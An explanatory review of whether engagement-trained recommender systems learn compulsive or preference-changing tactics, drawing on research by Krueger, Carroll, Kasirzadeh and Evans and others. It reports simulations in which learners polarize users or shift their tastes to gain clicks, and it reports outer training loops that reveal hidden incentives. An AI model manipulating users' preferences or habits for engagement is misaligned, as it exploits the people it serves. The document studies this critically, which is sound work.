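# Do learning systems trained on engagement discover compulsive tactics that nobody designed?

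## What would it mean for a system to discover a compulsive tactic?

A recommender system is software that chooses, from a large stock of items, the few that a person sees next, such as the videos in a feed or the posts at the top of a page. Firms usually tune these systems to raise engagement, which means measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, session length, messages sent or return visits. They tune some games and chatbots the same way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from the observation that many users seem to regret the time they spend on these products. One possible explanation is that engineers deliberately built in tactics that encourage compulsive use. Another is that nobody designed these tactics, and the training process found them by itself while optimizing for engagement.

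A compulsive tactic is a pattern of system behaviour that prolongs use by exploiting a weakness in how people learn or choose, rather than by giving them more of what they value. A system discovers such a tactic when training produces the pattern because it increases measured engagement, without any person having supplied it. Discovery in this sense doesn't require the system to understand people or want to harm them, and it leaves open whether the system has intent in a legal or formal sense.

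### Engagement and why firms train on it

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that users produce in ordinary use of a platform and that designers take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation is loose. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out more about it, or watch an addictive video out of temptation.

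Behaviour is still the most plentiful evidence a firm has, because every visit produces some, whereas surveys reach a very small fraction of users. Behaviour is also tied to revenue. In its third-quarter remarks, Meta (2025) credited its AI recommenders with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, and said that Reels, its short-video format, had an annual revenue run rate of over $50 billion. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) lists engagement levels alongside its reliance on advertising among the factors that could make its forecasts wrong. Subscription services depend on keeping subscribers, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, treats engagement as important because it is associated with retention. The study adds that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, although its model does not measure that benefit.

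Ranking by predicted engagement does raise use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public evidence around a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the platforms' full ranking systems also include many other factors.

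### How a recommender learns what to show

Take a short-video app. Moderators and filters first remove videos that break the rules. A fast search then cuts the remaining stock, possibly billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate and the app shows the top ones. The score is typically a weighted sum, along the lines of

score = w₁ × (chance of a click) + w₂ × (chance of a like) + w₃ × (expected watch time) + other signals.

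The simplest way to obtain those predictions is supervised learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes the usual cycle, in which the system logs what it showed and how people responded, trains a model on the log to predict responses, and serves whatever scores highest. A click predictor built this way learns only about videos the app has already shown. If the app never offers woodworking clips to a certain kind of viewer, the log contains no evidence that those viewers would have liked them.

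A bandit algorithm tries options whose results are uncertain, observes which ones do well, and shows those more often. This exploration helps a system learn people's tastes, but *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts bandits among the methods that optimize the immediate response and leave out later effects.

Such a system is a myopic learner, meaning its training counts only the immediate result of each action. If tonight's video makes a viewer more likely to come back tomorrow, or wears out the viewer's patience, training does not count that effect.

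Reinforcement learning can count those later effects. It treats a user's visits as one sequence and trains the system to maximize the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the engagement that follows at once, r₁ the engagement at the next step, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0 the learner is myopic. With γ near 1 it is a long-horizon learner, which can choose an early action for its later effects. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives the commercial case for this: a business may gain from an offer that loses money now if the offer builds loyalty.

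Suppose clip A brings 60 seconds of viewing tonight and has no effect on tomorrow's viewing, while clip B brings 40 seconds tonight and another 50 tomorrow. The myopic learner shows A. A long-horizon learner with γ at 0.9 values B at 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 85 seconds and shows B. That value is the same whether the extra 50 seconds come from the clip teaching the viewer something or from it breaking off in the middle of a story.

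An algorithm's type does not determine how far ahead it optimizes. *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018) describes a bandit method that weighs the immediate click against the clicks expected when the user returns. A longer horizon also does not always favour worse content. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years it was less active. A long-horizon learner may have an incentive to keep users satisfied as well as an incentive to change them, and having an incentive does not mean that it will act on it.

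### Wanting and enjoying

Research on addiction suggests that people don't pursue only what they enjoy, so engagement may be a misleading measure of enjoyment. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments in which rats lost nearly all the dopamine in certain reward regions of the brain. The rats never voluntarily ate or pursued any other reward, but they still made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without showing more pleasure in it. According to the theory, repeated drug use can make the "wanting" system lastingly over-reactive in vulnerable people while liking stays level or declines. The paper cites a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting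 alcohol more and more, while their liking of it stayed high and stable.

The theory was about drugs, so applying it to feeds requires separate evidence. In *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 749 people about fourteen substances and activities, including social media. Respondents imagined a situation of use, then rated how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. Wanting, measured by willpower, rose with the frequency, intensity and severity of use, but liking did not change. Because these are self-reports about habits that respondents already thought they overdid, they show an association but don't establish its cause.

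Results specific to social media are more mixed. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, tested 411 young adults and found that social media logos drew quick approach reactions. Stronger reactions were associated with more frequent checking but not with more problematic use, which was associated instead with self-reported urges. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the split itself as only apparent, and offers instead a theory in which a single specification of a reward explains both the effort to get it and the feeling on receiving it.

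Wanting drives the behaviour that a log records. If people can want something more without enjoying it more, a system could raise engagement by strengthening only the urge to continue, and the log would not show that enjoyment had stayed flat. Applying this to commercial feeds is an inference from the psychology and needs to be tested separately.

### Four tactics to look for

A *variable reward* arrives unpredictably, so the user cannot tell which action will bring it. Slot machines are the familiar example. In a feed, the rewards would be excellent clips scattered at irregular intervals among dull ones. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than a cue followed by a reward every time.

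A *cliffhanger* is a break at the point where an unanswered question makes it hard to stop. A serial ends an episode on one, and a chatbot could do something similar by ending each answer with a hint of something it hasn't revealed.

An *induced preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system's choices. For example, a feed might gradually move a viewer from varied interests towards one genre that reliably keeps them watching all evening. Many such shifts are welcome, since a good music recommender also changes its listeners' tastes. A shift becomes a compulsive tactic when it prolongs use by exploiting a user's weakness.

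*Targeting vulnerable users* means applying pressure to the people it works best on. Robinson and Berridge stress how much people differ, noting that only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted. In the survey by File and colleagues, impulsive people reported stronger wanting. A personalized system can act on such differences without a field marked "vulnerable", because users' responses from last week may be enough to identify the susceptible ones. Averages over all users can then look harmless even though a small group bears most of the effect.

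### Designed, selected and learned tactics

Any of the four could enter a product in one of three ways. A *designed tactic* is one that people thought of and built for its effect on use. Autoplay is an example when a team adds it so that the next video starts before the viewer has decided whether to watch it.

A *selected tactic* is one of several options, kept because a metric rose, whether or not anyone understood why. For example, a team might try twenty wordings of a notification on random groups of users and keep the one that brings the most people back. If that wording works by making people anxious that they have missed something, the team may never know.

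A *learned tactic* is a pattern that a training process assembles from simpler actions, such as choosing which item to show next or which words to write. For example, a recommender would have learned a tactic if it began spacing out a viewer's favourite clips without any instruction about spacing.

"The platform maximizes engagement" is too vague to distinguish these categories. Cunningham and colleagues identify four places where a metric can act as a goal: the company's headline targets, team targets measured over six to twelve months, the one- or two-week tests used to decide whether a feature launches, and the ranking score itself. Launch tests can produce selected tactics even if the ranking model plays no part. A single feed can also combine the categories. If video makers write cliffhangers and the recommender promotes them because people keep watching, the makers designed the tactic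 and the recommender selected it.

### Three tests for a claim of discovery

The *comparison test* requires that the tactic appear under engagement training but not under another objective, with the users and available options kept as similar as possible. Without that contrast, the pattern might come from the content, the users or the software. Milli, Carroll and colleagues provide a useful model in their audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about every tweet and assembled a third timeline from the ones the user most wanted to see.

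Tweets in the engagement ranking were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and also angrier than those in the timeline of tweets users said they wanted. The extra anger is therefore hard to explain by whom people follow or what they ask for. However, the audit covered a single point in time, and the timeline of wanted tweets drew on only about twenty tweets per person. Amplifying anger is also different from using a tactic that holds users against their own judgement.

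The *novelty test* requires that the tactic was not already in the prompt, the feature list or the option set. A chatbot fails it if its instructions tell it to end on a teaser. A simulated recommender fails it if the experimenter gave it a button marked "withhold the reward", because training then only had to find out that pressing the button raises engagement. The components may be present from the start, as videos are in any video app, but the pattern that makes them compulsive must come from training. By this standard a selected tactic is not a full discovery, because somebody, perhaps unwittingly, had already supplied the option and the metric only showed that it worked.

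The *weakness test*, which is the hardest to apply, requires that the tactic work through a weakness of the user rather than through better service. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping that someone would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

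Their model makes the difficulty exact. Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive one. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and is otherwise finished, so it gets value from 1/(1 − q) items on average. With probability p, an item also appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next without deciding anything. After the reflective self has finished, the session therefore runs on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. If a valued item is worth v, and every item costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere, the session is worth

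v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)].

If v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the average session lasts six items, five of them wanted, and is worth 4 to the user. A platform can lengthen the session to nine items by improving the content until q reaches 0.875. Eight items are then wanted, and the session is worth 7. The platform can also reach nine items by raising p to 0.8, but then only five are wanted and the session is worth 1. If p rises to 0.9, the value falls to −4, and a user who foresees this stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why heavy users abruptly quit.

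We need evidence from outside the usage log, such as what people say on reflection, to tell the two nine-item sessions apart. In the Twitter audit, users rated tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Stated preferences are also an imperfect standard, because the timeline built from them reduced hostility towards the reader's own political side but left hostility towards the other side about the same.

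Heavy use alone passes none of these tests. Suppose people spend four hours a day on a product. Without a version trained on something else for comparison, nobody can say that the engagement objective produced those hours. The figure also doesn't show whether an engineer, a launch test or a learning process supplied whatever keeps people there. Nor does it show whether the use is compulsive. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), which draws on interviews with users, concludes that watch time by itself cannot distinguish genuine engagement from compulsive viewing. Even evidence of harm doesn't show where a tactic came from. *Bonsai* (2025) cites an estimate that around one in four people worldwide show signs of problematic or addictive social media use. If that estimate is right, the problem is large, but it would be just as large if people had designed every tactic themselves.

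## When does a learner gain by changing its users, and when does it act on that?

Suppose an app has two items and shows one of them in each round. A viewer clicks on item A with probability 0.5 every time. The same viewer clicks on item B with probability 0.3 at first, but each showing of B raises that probability by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.9. If the app shows A for ten rounds, it can expect 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks. If it shows B every time, it can expect

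0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 6.9 clicks.

The two plans tie at five rounds, with 2.5 clicks each, and B leads from the sixth.

A myopic learner starts with A, because A brings more clicks now. A long-horizon learner starts with B, losing 0.3 expected clicks over the first two rounds but gaining more than that later, because the viewer's taste has changed. If the rounds never end and γ is the weight on the future, B is the better choice when γ + γ² + … + γ⁶ is greater than 2, which requires γ above about 0.69. A learner therefore gains by changing the viewer when the early loss is small, the change is quick and lasting, and the learner gives enough weight to future clicks.

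A myopic learner can also end up at B by accident. Suppose it occasionally tries B to see how well it does. After three tries the viewer clicks on B with probability 0.6, and a learner with up-to-date estimates switches to B for good. It has changed the viewer's taste even though its training objective didn't include the benefit of doing so.

Research on performative prediction studies predictions that affect their own targets, and it separates two ways of doing well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the error of a newly launched model into two parts. If D(old) is the data users produce under the current model and D(new) is the data they produce under its replacement, then

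error after launch = error on D(old) + [error on D(new) − error on D(old)].

A model lowers the first term by fitting users as they are, which is called learning. It lowers the bracketed term if launching it makes users easier to predict, which is called steering. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that this distinction applies to objectives in general, so it covers clicks as well as prediction error.

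Repeatedly retraining a model on the latest log optimizes only the first term. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey gives conditions under which this settles at a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data it produces. A stable point need not be the best one available. The two-item app has two stable points, one with A always on screen and B stuck at 0.3, and one with B always on screen at 0.9. A myopic learner stays at whichever one it reaches. Only a process that compares results after launch would favor the second.

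### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked which training processes lead a learner to gain by changing its users. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender can change who uses the service, for example by showing inflammatory articles that attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what individual users want. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. They become a problem when a firm scores a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, intending to improve its predictions, and the recommender raises its score by making users more predictable.

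An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. Training *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise the incentive is hidden. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the two-item app, the incentive to show B is present over ten rounds, but myopic training hides it.

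A recommender that leaves its users' tastes alone may have no revealed incentive to change them. It may also have one but lack the data or capacity to act on it, or have found something else that earns more reward. Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding a behaviour, because the behaviour can still occur by accident, as with the learner that tried B three times. To make a learner's behaviour easier to interpret, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

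### Two tests for myopic learners

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have an average of zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second has no randomness at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the second number's entire variance from the error one step later. The learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts the extra error now to reduce the later error.

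The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the last move was, defecting earns 1/2 more in the current round, while cooperating earns 1 more in the next round. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2, and cooperation is the better choice for any learner with γ above 0.5. The experimenters set γ to 0, so the learner was supposed to defect. Cooperation is the failure here because it shows that a learner meant to ignore the future is giving up current reward for later reward. Showing item B in the first round makes the same trade.

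Ordinary learners, trained without an outer loop, passed both tests almost without exception. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. After every interval of a set number of steps, it ranks the learners by score and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Because the copies include everything a learner has learned, this outer loop can select a behaviour directly. (A/B testing, which compares versions of a product, can also act as an outer loop.)

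With large populations and short intervals, learners under population-based training often failed. The reward hadn't changed, and each learner still trained only on the immediate result. But the outer loop scored each learner at the end of an interval, when a cooperator was already benefiting from its earlier cooperation. A large population made it more likely that a few learners would happen to cooperate, and copying spread their behaviour. Short intervals gave the outer loop more chances to select.

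A longer time scale can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between cooperation and reward, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and so tends to have a higher reward. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defection, it earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over a second learner. In the next round the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2 because it now follows its own defection. The outer loop then overwrites the original defector with a copy of the new one, which leaves two defectors and three cooperators, as before.

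Two control experiments distinguished between the explanations. One used a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over the interval. With this loop, the learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as the time-scale explanation predicts.

The other control removed the outer loop. It used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The learner had γ set to 0 and acted at random a tenth of the time. If it had cooperated and defected equally often in the past, independently of its current move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that seldom changes its move mostly receives two of the payoffs in the table, −1/2 for repeated defection and 0 for repeated cooperation. The two estimates can then stay almost equal.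 If the estimate for defection rises above the one for cooperation, the learner defects several times in a row, gets −1/2 for each repeat, and the estimate falls again.

In three of five runs, cooperation stayed at about 80 to 90%. The result looks less general in the appendix: across 30 runs, including those five, only ten learners mostly cooperated. The experimenters had given each of the ten one artificial memory of a bad defection and fixed its initial state at cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect. Still, the failure to act myopically persisted when the experimenters extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a game with two moves.

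### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again. Their method, context swapping, runs several learners in separate copies of the same environment and moves each learner to the next copy at every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because population-based training selects learners by comparing them with each other, a learner that benefits another lowers its own chance of being selected.

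In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary learners. The partial exception was a small population (ten learners) with a very short interval (one step), where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning runs, majority cooperation never appeared.

### A simulated news site

The third experiment used a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation drew a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender, a small neural network, tried to predict which article that user would click. The article it put at the top made that type of user more or less loyal to the site, in proportion to their interest in the article, and always increased their interest in that type of article.

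The experimenters ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and repeated them from the same random seeds with population-based training, whose outer loop selected for accuracy every ten steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the site.

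Better prediction alone didn't explain these effects. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive that the outer loop had revealed. The pattern also appeared only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

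Context swapping didn't help here. It mainly slowed learning in the runs without population-based training, and it had no noticeable effect on the rate or extent of shift in the runs that used population-based training. The experimenters think this happened because the copies of the site diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. This seriously limits context swapping in real products, where no two groups of users stay identical for long.

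Krueger and his co-authors stress that they built the shift into this environment by writing a rule that every recommendation increases interest in its topic. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that an outer loop can increase the speed or size of a shift without any change to the metric, not the claim that news feeds change people's interests. It passes the comparison test from the previous section reasonably well, since the runs differed only in how training selected learners. It doesn't address the weakness test, because the simulated users have no reflective judgement that a tactic could override. The learners were also trained for predictive accuracy rather than time spent on a site.

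### What a longer horizon changes

The experiments show that a myopic learner may act on the future anyway. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask when influencing the user is the best strategy under a given objective. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning by giving the user a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and whatever else affects how the user rates an action. Actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ.

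They argue that reinforcement learning recommenders implicitly maximize the sum of *real-time rewards*,

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …,

because each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further exposure scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Influence therefore pays from the third step, although the original Bob would never have wanted it.

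Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on Bob by comparing how his cognitive state evolves under the system with how it would evolve if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal strategy changes that evolution. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar baseline, with limits on the size of each change and on the total. Carroll and colleagues' definition includes side effects that don't help earn the reward, which definitions based on causal diagrams generally leave out. Because it concerns optimal strategies, it doesn't establish whether a given training process would find one.

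Their main theorem covers a user with two cognitive states, where one action permanently moves the user from the first to the second. If some strategy earns more per step on average in the second state than any strategy can earn by staying in the first, then over a long enough horizon, every strategy that maximizes real-time reward moves the user to the second state. This is because moving the user gives up a fixed amount of reward, while the advantage of the second state grows with every step. The same reasoning applies to the two-item app, although it has more than two levels of taste. Showing B loses 0.3 clicks at the beginning and eventually gains 0.4 clicks per round.

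Short horizons aren't necessarily safe. Some earlier papers recommended myopia, while others gave examples of harmful influence at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating the horizon's effects. A longer horizon makes slower forms of influence possible, since a system can't learn a ten-step tactic from five-step episodes. It also leaves more time to make up for an initial loss. But it can reveal later losses that a short horizon misses. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes trust later, so a myopic recommender shows it, while one that counts later visits may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

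The same influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In one constructed example, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influencing the user gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 at each later step. The influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. When several tactics are available, a firm that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make habit-forming patterns worthwhile instead. Carroll and colleagues present this possibility as hypothetical, and say it remains an open empirical question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term influence.

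A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube trained a model to predict how long a viewer's whole session would last after each possible recommendation, and chose the video with the highest prediction. Each choice looks myopic, but the prediction includes later viewing, which depends on what the system will recommend later. If the firm repeatedly launches the model, records the results and retrains it, the recommendation strategy improves step by step. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, it converges on the strategy a long-horizon learner would find.

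Suppose the two-item app starts with a policy of always showing A, trains on total clicks over the remaining rounds, and has a log that includes occasional showings of B to viewers at every level of taste. At first, showing B once and then returning to A looks worthwhile only for viewers who already click on B with probability 0.6 or more, so after the first retraining the app shows B to those viewers. Now B also looks worthwhile for viewers at 0.5, because the app will keep showing it to them once they reach 0.6. The second retraining adds these viewers, and two more add viewers at 0.4 and then new viewers at 0.3, provided enough rounds remain. The app has arrived at the taste-changing strategy by only ever picking the highest score.

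In real systems, predictions contain errors, users and content change between retrainings, and filters and diversity rules alter the final choice. Carroll and his co-authors note that nobody has yet measured how much these complications reduce a system's ability to influence users.

### Whose preferences should count?

Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob really values the later conspiracy content at 100 each time requires assuming that his earlier and later scores are on a common scale and can be added. Another example makes that assumption look doubtful. In a user's ordinary state, being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0. In the altered state, the scores are 25 and 20. The user prefers to be left alone in both states, by 5 points each time. Yet a system that keeps influencing the user moves them into the altered state and soon gets 20 per step instead of 5,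 so influence maximizes real-time reward except at the very last step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement they use:

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Can reward moving the user to states with higher scores |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores any objections the user had earlier |
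| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock the user into old preferences |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the user would have held without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no change to the natural course | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Still allows tactics such as clickbait |
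| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Designers must justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user | Often permits only inaction |

If everything is scored by the user's initial preferences, later preferences don't affect the score. This may remove the incentive to change them, but it can also lead a system to keep serving a preference the user no longer has. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him there while he is miserable.

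ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, permits a strategy only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as inaction. It also rules out a strategy if another permitted one is better for some version of the user and worse for none. This allows influence that all versions welcome, such as helping someone who can't choose between two careers when either would be better than staying undecided. In Bob's case, the only permitted strategy is to leave him alone.

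All these comparisons use invented users, and both their reward functions and how those functions change are fully known. The designer of a real feed would have to estimate both from behaviour, and would also have to decide what counts as inaction for a product that has to show something. Even in their simple clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default feed, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

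## Do simulated recommenders learn to change people's tastes and habits?

Researchers have mainly used simulated users to test whether ordinary learning algorithms act on an incentive to change users. A simulated user is a small program that reacts to each recommendation by rules the researchers wrote. Researchers can see its tastes directly, which they can't do with a log of clicks, and they can run the same user again under a different recommender.

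### A recommender that polarized its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small recommender of political articles. It makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time picking a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for every click. It doesn't know the user's politics. It sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. The five kinds of user start with these chances of clicking:

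| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research in which exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes increased polarization.

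They specify only that the factor averages more than 1, but this example assumes it is always 1.1. A recommender that showed the strong-left user only left-wing articles could expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it started with seven right-wing articles, it could expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but they would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the ceiling. Showing left-wing articles in the other 23 recommendations would then yield about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

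The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. Industry mostly uses Q-learning with neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version because it provably converges on the best strategy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless strategy and missed one that earned more clicks.

The trained recommender first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and their clicks revealed which kind of users they were. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. For the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which these users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it couldn't change, it followed their initial preferences. The same pattern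 appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in training, and repeated retraining led to the same strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender can learn user tampering if it can change a user's preferences and would gain expected engagement by doing so. It exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This is a precise version of the comparison test, but their published comparisons don't include a recommender trained under that condition. The centrist user is a partial substitute, since the polarizing pattern disappeared for the one kind of user on whom it couldn't work.

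Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a simple hand-written one, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the source that had the highest click rate so far. The two strategies got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner polarized its users even though another strategy worked about as well. But the hand-written strategy polarizes users too. On average, a third of its ten random articles come from the side that a partisan user opposes, and each of those articles strengthens the user's leaning. The similar totals may therefore mean that deliberate sequencing added little to what random recommendations do by accident.

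The recommender learned a tactic that nobody designed. It had three sources to choose from and no option labelled "polarize", so the sequence of probing, provoking and then serving the user came from training. It is less clear whether the tactic is compulsive, because the simulated users have click probabilities but no opinion about whether they would be better off clicking less.

### Feedback loops without planning

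Tastes can also run to extremes when the recommender looks no further than the next click. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user with a level of interest in each of 100 items. Zero interest means a 50% chance of a click. A click changes the user's interest in an item by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ. The value of δ differs from item to item and lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Each time the recommender shows an item, the expected change in interest is therefore

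δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1).

If δ is 0.01 and the chance of a click is 73%, interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing. If the chance is 27%, it falls by the same amount. When δ is positive, interest tends to move away from zero in whichever direction it started, and it moves faster the further it goes. When δ is negative, interest tends to move back toward zero, as when people tire of a song. Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests *degenerate* if they end up arbitrarily far from where they began.

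They compared five recommenders, each showing five items at every one of 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The user's interests changed fastest, by a wide margin, under a recommender that knew every item's δ and showed the five items with the highest values. This strategy also maximizes clicks in the long run. Interests changed second fastest under a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five strongest. They changed more slowly under two bandit algorithms, which had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random recommendation. Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

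Far-sighted choices of items therefore sped up the change, but short-sighted choices were enough to produce it. The experimenters gave the recommender with the fastest effect the values of δ, so it had not discovered anything. Random recommendation also pushed interests outwards, so in this model the user's own reactions cause the drift, and the recommender determines how fast it happens and which items benefit.

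Adding a little random error to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the drift, because the errors uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the initial favourites. Larger errors slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items stopped it under both bandit algorithms, which kept exploring, but not under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* studies a similar loop in a recommender based on matrix factorization, a method that predicts tastes from patterns shared across users. The simulated users' tastes drift towards what the system recommends, and the system adapts to their new tastes. The paper also reports a trial on a large video service, where reducing potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that amplifying a taste does not always maximize engagement.

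*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose preferences never change. Each user chooses one item per round based on its appeal and its position in the list, where the tenth item gets about 16% of the weight of the first. The paper tests recommenders based on popularity, item content, social connections and matrix factorization, along with a random one and an ideal one given each user's true valuation of every item.

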